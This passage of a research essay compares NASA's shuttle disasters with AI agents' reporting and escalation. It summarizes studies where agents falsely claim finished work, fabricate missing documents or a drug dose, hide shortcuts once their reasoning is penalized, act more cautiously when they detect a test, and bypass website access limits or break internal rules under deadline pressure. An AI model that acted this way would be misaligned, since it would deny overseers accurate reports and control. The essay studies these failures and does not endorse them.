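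The Challenger launch decision depended on a single evening's teleconference, while Columbia's engineers had more than a week and exchanged information freely across several NASA centers. But because they held so many separate conversations, nobody presented the whole case to the people in charge. No safety staff took part in the Challenger call, and although they attended Columbia's meetings, they mostly listened and agreed.

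Structural secrecy explains less about Columbia than about Challenger. The officials who could have delayed Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol had objected. Ham and Dittemore, however, knew about the foam strike within a day, and Ham heard directly that the analysis was uncertain. Although they lacked important details, they knew enough to ask for them.

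## AI agents that report work they did not do

Columbia's managers knew about the foam strike, but someone who gives an AI agent a long job may learn of a problem only if the agent's final report mentions it. Since late 2025, several research teams have compared agents' reports with records of what the agents did. Many of the reports overstated what the agents had done, even though the agents had no promotions to lose and, as far as anyone can tell, no fear of awkward conversations.

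### Broken tools and missing files

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, the 2025 study that introduced the term "agentic upward deception", defines it by comparing the agent's final report, *R*, with the full record of its actions, *τ*. A function Φ takes the user's goal, *g*, and one of these two accounts. It returns 1 if the account shows success and 0 if it shows failure. Upward deception occurs when

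Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since both values are 0 or 1, an agent counts as deceptive only when it reports success and the record shows failure. The definition does not require intent, so an agent that reported success because it misunderstood its results would also count.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each designed so that something ordinary would go wrong. An agent could always pass by telling the user what had happened. It would pass even if it invented the contents of a missing file, as long as it gave some hint that they were invented.

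| What went wrong | What counted as deception | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | Not reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Not reporting the gap | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file would not open, but one with a similar name would | Using the other file without saying so | 54% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a document | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–97.5% |
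| The document did not exist online | Not reporting that it was missing | about 60% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and gave no hint that they had invented it. On average, this happened in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and about 45% of those where the document did not exist. All these figures are for models released in 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1, and the rates for newer models may be quite different.

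The agents often had the bad news but did not report it. One searched a file for a patient's dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, and its log contained the entry "Dose found: None". It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

To find out what made agents more likely to hide a failure, the researchers changed the instructions for three models that had done so especially often. Many tasks had required the answer in a fixed format, such as a single choice from a list. Without that requirement, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. An agent that may answer only A, B, C or D cannot report that the file would not open, so the required format caused some of the silence. But around half of the failures or more still went unreported without it.

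Telling agents not to guess, and to report anything unusual promptly, also reduced the rate of undisclosed failures, from about 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi and from 78% to 30% for GLM. This suggests that the agents could often notice and report a failure, but did not do so until they were told to. Head and colleagues' role-playing managers, who had clear instructions to pass on bad news, were also less reluctant to do so than the researchers had expected. But an instruction that leaves a quarter to a half of failures hidden gives little protection to someone relying on a medical record.

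### Reviews that skipped files

An agent with a broken tool is in an unusual position because it cannot do what the user wants. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, instead gave agents long jobs that they could finish. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five jobs: planning a software team's work from its backlog, checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and reviewing three sets of code or configuration files. The files for each job fit within every model's context window, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

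Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, or results it did not obtain. Smyth and colleagues checked for this leniently, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. An agent could therefore get credit for reading a file if a search happened to return such a line.

Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it only 19.6% of the time. The researchers call both the false claims and the omissions "misleading", which makes 80.4% of incomplete reviews misleading, or about 55% of all runs.

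Grok 4.6 misled the user in 62 of 100 runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 36 of 100. Grok falsely claimed a complete review in 8 runs and didn't mention the gap in its review in another 54. Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 runs but never left the gap unmentioned. Counting only false claims would therefore have made Grok look far more honest than Opus 5.

The researchers had planted defects in some of the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check those files. As with Edmondson's hospital units, anyone who judged by the error count alone would have ranked the reports that admitted skipping files last.

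In a further 1,200 runs, the team either required six Claude and GPT models to hand parts of the review to subagents or forbade them to do so. Agents with subagents more often read every file. But when they missed some, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models as a group, this rate was higher than without subagents. The agent writing the final report may sometimes have repeated a subagent's false claim in good faith, because it normally sees only the subagent's closing message. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them.

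OverclaimBench does not measure how often agents skip files in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined most of the jobs by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied what agents told developers during real work on public software projects. They sampled 435 reports and compared each with the record of the session up to that point. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

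A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could establish. One agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. The agent's assurance would have been unsupported even if the plugin had started, because nobody had tried it in the real program.

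Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing a good deal of real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." But it had sent the work to the wrong place, which the tests could not detect, so the request the user cared about was unchanged.

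Other errors look like plain mistakes. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list had grown to 14, an error with no obvious benefit to the model.

Sorting out a challenged claim took users an average of 4.3 more turns. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median under six. These figures cover only the errors that users caught. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, with access to the records, it found about 60% of those the researchers had identified. It found 87% when it followed a procedure based on the kinds of error they had cataloged.

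Yang and colleagues do not present 37% as a rate for coding agents in general. The logs came from developers who had chosen to publish them, and gaps in the record made some claims impossible to check.

### False claims, omissions and honest mistakes

The studies counted different things in different situations, so these percentages are not evidence that agents became more or less honest between 2025 and 2026.

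| Study | Situation | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* | Someone has made the job impossible | Not reporting an unreadable file | 62.5% of those tasks |
| Smyth and colleagues | The job is long but possible | Claiming a full review, or not mentioning the gap | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary coding work | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% of reports |

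Suppose a user asks an agent to review 20 files and it reads only 15. If the agent then writes "I reviewed all 20 files", it makes a false claim. If it writes "I found three security problems" without mentioning the five unread files, it misleads the user by omission. The false claim could also be an honest mistake, if the agent lost track and believed it had finished. A reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the agent knew the claim was false.

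The transcript helps somewhat in distinguishing concealment from error. Smyth and colleagues counted a statement as an explicit overclaim only when the transcript contradicted it, which rules out many errors about the outside world, such as a wrong guess about why a program crashed. Yang and colleagues included such guesses. Even a contradiction in the transcript does not prove that the model was hiding anything, because a model can overlook something in its context, much as a person can forget what is in their own notes.

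Another approach is to ask the agent directly, as the Mayor did by telephoning the site engineer in the Crossrail example. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes many such conversations. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, difficult jobs, and they often stopped early and reported that they had finished. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers and said the job was done even though the script had printed errors. When asked later, it readily described the failure.

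An engineer who answered like this would seem to have been withholding the problem. With a model it is less clear, because the question may prompt it to reread the record and notice what it had missed. Greenblatt was unsure whether the models had recognized the problem when they wrote their reports, and suspected learned habits and self-serving reasoning more than deliberate lying. Either way, users may get a better account by asking the model directly than they got from the report, but only if they think to ask.

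### How reward can favor a false report

Greenblatt calls this behavior "apparent-success-seeking", because the models seem to pursue the appearance of having done well. The essay blames it mainly on the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. This is a best guess from using the models rather than the result of an experiment, but the mechanism is easy to follow. In the case of the 20-file review, it would work like this:

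1. During training, the model attempts the review many times. It sometimes reads everything and sometimes stops early, and its reports on the incomplete reviews vary. Some admit the gap and some claim that the review is complete.
2. As in the flight-booking example, a grader that sees only the report cannot tell a complete review from a false claim of one.
3. The grader gives a higher score to reports that describe a complete review than to reports that admit a gap.
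4. Training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely, including the false claims.
5. The model then makes more such claims in later work, even when nobody is scoring it.

The model doesn't need to fear anything, expect punishment, or even know that a grader exists, because training adjusts it the same way regardless.

A small calculation shows how much checking would be needed to prevent this. Suppose the grader gives 90 points to a report of a complete review and 50 to an admission that the review is partial. It checks the transcript in a fraction *c* of cases and gives nothing if it finds a false claim. A false claim then earns an average of 90 × (1 − *c*) points, which is more than 50 unless

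*c* > 4/9, or about 44%.

If the grader gave 70 points for an admission instead, it would need to check only about 22% of attempts to discourage false reports. Developers can therefore either check more often or give more credit for admissions. Confession training, discussed later, is based on the second approach. Prendergast's yes-men face a similar incentive because their pay depends on matching the manager's opinion, but Prendergast assumed that workers calculate what to say.

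The mechanism also suggests that false reports would be most common on hard tasks. On an easy task, a model can earn the full score by doing the work, so it gains little from a false claim. Longer tasks are harder to finish, but claiming to have finished them is just as easy. Greenblatt saw the most overselling on large tasks that a program could not easily check, and noticed that models tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on when training teaches a model to bluff, cites a related pattern in coding experiments by Wu and Tang. The models went back to honest solutions for a while, but cheating took over when honest work earned too little reward.

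Smyth and colleagues offer another possible explanation, in which training never rewards a false claim. Suppose every review in training had three files, and the model always read all three and ended with a statement that it had reviewed everything. It might have learned to do the whole job and describe it accurately, or only to end with that statement. The two habits would look identical until someone gave the model 200 files. In the second case, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, the model has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it trained on.

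Better grading would not fix goal misgeneralization, because even a grader who read every training transcript would have found no false claims to mark down. The developer would have to add training jobs that the model sometimes fails to finish. But if the problem is that the grader cannot see the work, adding harder jobs without changing the grader would make the problem worse.

### Penalizing the admission

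Developers can also make reporting worse while trying to stop misconduct. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. If training penalizes mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

A passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence of this. To estimate how training affects written reasoning, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any model it released. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

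Of every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, about 11 would have been silent and 89 open. If the total rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. A developer who only counted shortcut-related words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

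Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it fairly likely that training on the reasoning caused the fall, although the two runs may have differed in some other way. The written reasoning is closer to an employee's private notes than to the final report a user receives. Such notes are useful to an investigator partly because the employee did not write them to make a good impression.

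*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. A developer rewards a coding agent when its code passes tests, but some of the tasks have no solution, so honest work on them earns no reward. If the developer penalizes the cheating it detects, the agent turns to cheating that the developer can't detect, and the developer's monitoring results still look good.

If the developer also rewards the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, hidden cheating still spreads at first, but the agent gradually switches to reporting because a correct report earns a higher reward. The developer has to check some of these reports, since otherwise the agent could collect the reward by calling solvable tasks impossible. Similarly, Levitt and Snyder's principal pays for a canceled project, because in both models an agent with nothing else to offer will report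 bad news only if it is rewarded for doing so.

### Testing the reward explanation

Experiments identified some of the causes in this section. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* reports that changing the answer format and the instructions changed the models' behavior. Smyth and colleagues did the same with subagents. These experiments show what makes a trained model report more or less honestly, but they cannot show how it came to overclaim. Smyth and colleagues state that they did not test whether reward was responsible.

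Some parts of the reward explanation have direct support. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and in which training on human ratings made models more convincing without improving their accuracy as much. Yang and colleagues describe a closer case, in which developers trained a model, Qwen-AgentWorld, to predict what a software tool would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and another model acting as judge gave it higher scores even though the predictions were no more accurate. This shows that training can reward the appearance of success, but the model was simulating a tool, not reporting its own work to a user.

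Smyth and colleagues report that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, and that OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company knows how it trained the model, so its explanation deserves some weight, but an explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. This does not prove that the training failed, because nobody tested the same models without it. The models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they stopped early.

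Researchers can get closer to the cause by testing a model at several points during its training. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this to find out whether models learn to follow their grader's preferences. They took copies of a model after different amounts of reward training and used invented documents to teach each copy what its grader liked and what someone else, such as the user, liked. They then tested whose preferences each copy tried to satisfy. Smyth and colleagues cite the results as evidence that reward training can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. The result may depend on how the developer trains the model.

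*Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a group of agents through training with collective rewards and found a change that looks more like employee silence than overclaiming. The researchers periodically put the agents in situations involving an unsafe product, a takeover of control from humans, or a cyberattack. Throughout training, the agents refused to take part and nearly always recognized what was wrong. But they had almost stopped telling humans about the takeover by step 100 and about the cyberattack by step 150, and had not resumed by step 200. Normalization does not explain their silence, since they still saw the problem. The timing suggests that something in the training caused the silence, but does not show which part.

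Researchers could test the reward explanation more directly by training two copies of a model on the same long jobs. The first copy's grader would read only the final report, while the second's would also read the transcript. If reward for apparent success is the main cause, the second copy should overclaim much less. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate the grader's effect from that of the tasks.

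Such tests may become harder to interpret as models get better at recognizing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative experiments in which Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the test measured agents' behavior. Across a larger set of tests, it took shortcuts about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. At first, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice suspected the graders had flagged innocent runs by mistake, but a closer look at the code showed that the graders were right. The model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

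## How AI agents decide whether to consult a human

An agent that asks a question halfway through a job gives its user a chance to prevent a mistake that the final report might never mention. But questions take the user's time, and an agent that asked about everything would save nobody any work. Agents constantly choose whether to ask, because editing a file or sending a message without asking is in effect a decision not to consult anyone.

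### When a question is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an agent should ask. Suppose that a question costs the human *A*, mostly in time, and that acting on a wrong answer costs *E*. Acting on a right answer costs nothing. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, acting without asking costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average. The agent should ask when this is more than *A*, which is the same as saying

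*p* < 1 − *A*/*E*.

An agent should consult its principal when its estimated chance of being right is below the escalation threshold. If asking a question carries a loss of 1 and an error carries a loss of 4, the threshold is 75%, where the expected loss from acting is also 1. An agent with a 70% chance of being right should ask, because acting has an expected loss of 1.2. At 80%, the expected loss from acting is only 0.8, so the agent should go ahead.

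An employee deciding whether to speak up also has to consider what the boss might do in return. Here both downsides fall on the principal, so an agent that follows the rule makes the choice its principal would want.

The rule assumes that the human is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, and the small model has already finished its own work, the threshold is *q* − *A*/*E*. With the same costs and a stronger model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. The threshold is higher early in a long job, when handing over would also save the cost of finishing. Shaikh assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on every case, although it will often have trouble with the same cases as the small model.

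An agent can apply the rule only to its own estimate of *p*. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the agent overestimates *p* by 15 points. It will then act whenever the true *p* is at least 60%, even though it should ask when *p* is below 75%. If it underestimates *p* by 15 points, it will ask whenever the true *p* is below 90%, including cases between 75% and 90% that it should have handled itself.

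If cases are spread evenly over these ranges, both mistakes waste an average of 0.3 per affected case. But users notice every needless question and may never learn of a question the agent should have asked. Developers who respond to complaints could therefore end up with overconfident agents.

### Thresholds that vary from model to model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest canceled a booking. They gave each model a simple statistical rule for predicting the outcome and told it how often the rule was right. The model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a human. By comparing cases with different stated accuracies, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass the case to a human half the time.

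| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, relative to a question, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the model would usually ask even if it were certain to be right. The models had no information about costs in this test, so most of the thresholds would suit some job, but a user could not have guessed them. The larger Qwen model asked more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini asked much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Stronger models have since replaced these, but swapping one model for another may still unintentionally change how often the agent asks for help.

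To estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy, the researchers removed the stated accuracy and measured how often the model consulted a human. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case, the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, since its behavior implied an accuracy of 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%. But the implied figure was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high when the model judged whether comments were toxic. This method assumes that a model's own confidence affects its decisions in the same way as a stated accuracy, which may not be true.

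Telling a model how much worse an error is than a question did not always help. When Qwen3.5-9B learned that an error was four times as bad as a question, it made the better choice by that measure 63.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% before. Letting it reason at length made no difference by itself, but doing both raised the figure to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, doing both raised the figure from 64.7% to 87.1%.

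Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the error rate from the stated accuracy, multiplied it by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on movie recommendations, which the training examples did not include.

### Misjudging the case and the need for review

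The trained model did so well because it was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as a question, the arithmetic favored acting for nearly any number in that range. The model made the right choice in only 48% to 68% of those cases.

An agent judges whether its answer is right using the same understanding of the case that produced the answer. If an agent mistakes a company's live customer database for an old copy and plans to delete it, that mistake makes the deletion look correct and asking a human look unnecessary.

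A general correction for overconfidence does little to prevent errors that come from misunderstandings an agent cannot detect. Imagine an agent that understands 90 cases out of 100 and gets about 95% of them right. It misunderstands the other ten and gets only three right. Because it cannot tell the two groups apart, it estimates a 95% chance of being right in every case. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%. If it lowered every estimate to that figure but consulted a human only when an estimate was below 75%, it would still ask about none of the ten cases it misunderstood, which produce 7 of its 11.5 expected errors.

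Shaikh likewise concludes that better estimates matter more than a cleverer rule for using them, and that agents do the most damage when they are confidently wrong. The agent in the database example would be safer with a fixed rule that every deletion needs approval, because it would apply whatever the agent believed about the database.

### Hints from peers

An agent that would have asked for a review may change its mind after hearing from others. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Consensus* with 480 scenarios in areas such as banking, hiring and workplace safety. In each one, four copies of a model had to approve something, block it or send it for further review. One scenario involved a $5 million transfer that passed through several new, anonymous digital wallets. The client had complete paperwork but gave a vague explanation, and the right answer was to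 send the transfer for review.

The agents first decided alone. In another version, they also read comments hinting that the group favored a wrong answer, without mentioning a vote. The agents then decided and estimated what the others had privately decided. The researchers had prepared the comments in advance, so the agents did not influence one another.

The comments reduced accuracy in all nine models. The loss ranged from 12.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47.8 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, which fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 47.3% of the scenarios, at least three of the four Qwen-2.5-7B agents were right on their own and at most one was right after reading the comments. Neutral comments reduced accuracy much less in most models.

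When the agents could also see what the others had decided privately, eight of the nine models returned to within two points of their original accuracy. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, became slightly less accurate than it had been with the comments alone.

The agents may have recovered because they learned that they had misread their colleagues, or because they copied their colleagues' private decisions, which were mostly right. However, the models that misread their colleagues more often were not always more likely to change their decisions. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong about the others' views more often than Qwen-2.5-7B (74% of the time versus 56%), but it moved from the right answer to the suggested one less often (13% of cases versus 42%).

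Asking for a review was the right answer in a third of the scenarios. The accuracy figures combine all three answers, so they do not show how often agents decided against asking for a review because of the comments. They do show that agreement among several agents can be poor evidence that each would have reached the same conclusion alone. Sheshanarayana and colleagues recommend recording each agent's judgment before it hears from the others.

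### Supervisors and memories

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 210 workplace tasks with opportunities for misconduct, which meant disclosing restricted information, damaging data or systems, or doing the work badly. In different versions of each task, the supervisor, the peers and the agent's long-term memory could each encourage caution, encourage harm or do neither. The study measures misconduct, not silence, so an agent that behaved well but told nobody about a danger could still have counted as safe.

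With no encouragement in either direction, 26.7% of runs involved misconduct. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a harmful one raised the rate by 42.7 percentage points, compared with 39.8 for the same change in peers and 33.5 for memory. Luo and colleagues compare the effect of supervisors to research on abusive bosses, whose employees sometimes retaliate. But the harmful supervisors also asked agents to act before getting approval or to disclose restricted material, so obedience may explain much of the effect.

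Agents disclosed restricted information more often under two harmful influences (60.1% of runs) than under three (50.3%) or none (16.5%). The researchers suggest that a third influence may add little pressure once two are present, and may even conflict with them, but they did not test this explanation.

Protective peers helped little. When the supervisor was harmful, they reduced misconduct by 5.8 points on average, and only three of the six models improved. When the agent had harmful memories, adding a supportive supervisor and protective peers did not offset them. Misconduct rose by 14.5 points, with increases in all six models. Luo and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that explanations based on an employee's resentment or sense of injustice cannot account for it. Until someone explains it, developers should not assume that protective peers will make up for harmful memories.

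### Whether a harmless history changes the decision

Some of the harmful memories in Workerville recorded precedents for acting first and worrying about approval later. These memories are the part of the experiment most like NASA's record of accepted damage. But other harmful memories contained grudges and conspiracy theories, and the published totals do not separate their effect from that of the precedents.

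Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether an agent learns from what happens to its peers. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation that favored certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the rest. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models, by 41 and 28 percentage points. News that a peer had been fined often had a larger effect, raising one model's compliance from 8% to 92%.

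This is only a partial test of normalization. Escaping an audit suggests that punishment is unlikely, whereas the engineers who accepted O-ring damage had come to believe the damage itself was tolerable. The purchasing agents also heard about a single event that happened to someone else, while NASA's engineers had seen their own shuttle return safely many times.

A closer test would give two copies of an agent the same anomaly, such as a backup that finishes with a warning. One copy would have notes showing that the warning had appeared 20 times before, that someone had accepted it each time and that nothing had gone wrong. The other copy would have no such history. Researchers would compare how often the two asked for help.

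If the first copy asked fewer questions, it would not necessarily be making a mistake, since 20 harmless warnings are some evidence that the warning is harmless. The experiment would therefore need another version in which the warning gets slightly worse each time, to show whether the agent's sense of what is normal shifts as it did for the inspectors of the cracked machine part.

### Pressure to finish

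The threshold formula deals with doubt about whether an answer is right. An agent may also need to consult someone because it lacks permission, even when it is sure an action would work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The right response was to leave the task unfinished and report back.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
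|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents were under pressure to finish, the rate at which they broke rules stated in documents ranged from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another. Ignorance of the rules explains very little of this, since in 98.3% of those violations the rule was already in the agent's context before it first used one of the organization's work tools. In 89% of the violations that another model examined in detail, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

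The agents apparently gave more weight to the user's request than to rules they found while working. This can be a problem for organizations because the person who assigns a task may not know every rule that applies to it. The user also may not learn afterwards that the agent broke a rule. According to the published counts, in 60 of 178 final reports in the sample, the agent falsely claimed to have complied. These reports resemble the false completion reports described earlier.

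A deadline had an even stronger effect on the purchasing assistants. When the regulation was weakly enforced and nothing else told the agents to obey the law, an urgent request reduced compliance to 9% or less in all 12 models. When Okamoto and colleagues added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, only one model returned to full compliance. Across the study, the agents mentioned the regulation in their reasoning in 96% of violations, so a manager who read the reasoning could have caught most of them.

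Claude has also worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's testing and everyday work. In some, Claude bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. In others, it submitted a sensitive form it should not have, or used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. An agent that treated a restriction as a reason to consult someone would have stopped and described the obstacle.

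Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The lack of harm is only slightly reassuring, as with any near miss. The company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The cases are examples, so they do not show how often Claude stops when it should.

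Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automated check. When a model seems to be trying to escape its testing environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so alerting a human no longer depends on the model recognizing that it should ask.

### When the doubt reaches another agent

In a team of agents, a subordinate agent may report its doubts to a senior agent instead of a human. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models senior roles and changed the material they received from subordinates.

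The models, acting as judges, were given a lawyer's argument that misstated the history of the case and a court record that contained the truth. They repeated the false statement as fact in only 2.9% of rulings, but with ordinary instructions, they pointed out the error in just 9%. In most rulings, they neither repeated the error nor told anyone about it.

The models did worse when they had to weigh opinions. Acting as conference chairs deciding whether to accept a research paper, they read three vague reviews on one side and one specific review on the other. The vague majority always opposed the conference's real decision, and the models followed it 48% of the time on average, with a range of 20% to 71%. Deference explains only part of this, because models that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference 31% of the time. A second senior agent, which could read everything the first had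 read, agreed with the first's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases.

The most relevant result for upward reporting comes from simulated parliamentary inquiries. Witnesses attached two limitations to each important claim, such as a small sample or a narrow scope. When the models cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations 47% of the time on average, with rates from 20% to 65% depending on the model. These figures are better for comparing models than as absolute rates, because three people who labeled a sample of the same reports disagreed so much that their own estimates of the rate ranged from 14% to 85%.

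Suppose a subagent reports that it found no errors but could open only 12 of 20 files. The subagent has properly disclosed this limit, but if the senior agent then tells the user only that the team found no errors, the user has no reason to ask about the other eight files. Columbia's managers similarly missed the uncertainty about the foam strike because they received it through a summary and a few brief answers.

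Reminding the senior agents of their duties reduced these failures. They followed the vague majority 28% of the time, down from 48%, and dropped both limitations 33% of the time, down from 47%.

### How developers and users lower their guard

The people responsible for AI agents can come to see an agent's failure to stop and ask as routine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies show the same pattern that preceded the Challenger loss, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Competition makes safety work look like delay, and each model released without a disaster makes the next release easier to justify. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

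The argument is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Safety researchers have left AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but both could happen in an organization that was learning from experience. To tell the difference, Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest that companies are normalizing danger. The three historical cases also cannot show how often such drift leads to disaster, because all three ended in one.

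Anthropic's October report seems to be only limited evidence against the argument. A company that had come to see these actions as normal would have little reason to investigate and publish them, but NASA documented O-ring damage in detail while it continued to fly. A better sign of learning would be for a company to keep restrictions in place, or delay a release, until it had corrected the behavior.

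Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes a similar warning by Johann Rehberger about organizations that use or sell AI. Rehberger is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Organizations reduce human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. A clean record is especially weak evidence here because it may only mean that nobody has attacked yet.

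Individual users may become less careful too. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, testers who had already answered many requests were less likely to refuse it. Fatigue or growing trust could explain the difference.

Either way, careless approval removes the reason to ask. By Shaikh's formula, a question is worthwhile only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the agent's by more than *A*/*E*. With *A* = 1 and *E* = 4, that margin is 25 percentage points. A user who approves everything is right exactly as often as the agent, so asking takes time and prevents no errors. An agent that adapted to such a user would be correct, by this formula, to stop asking.

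## Reporting channels that protect the bearer of bad news

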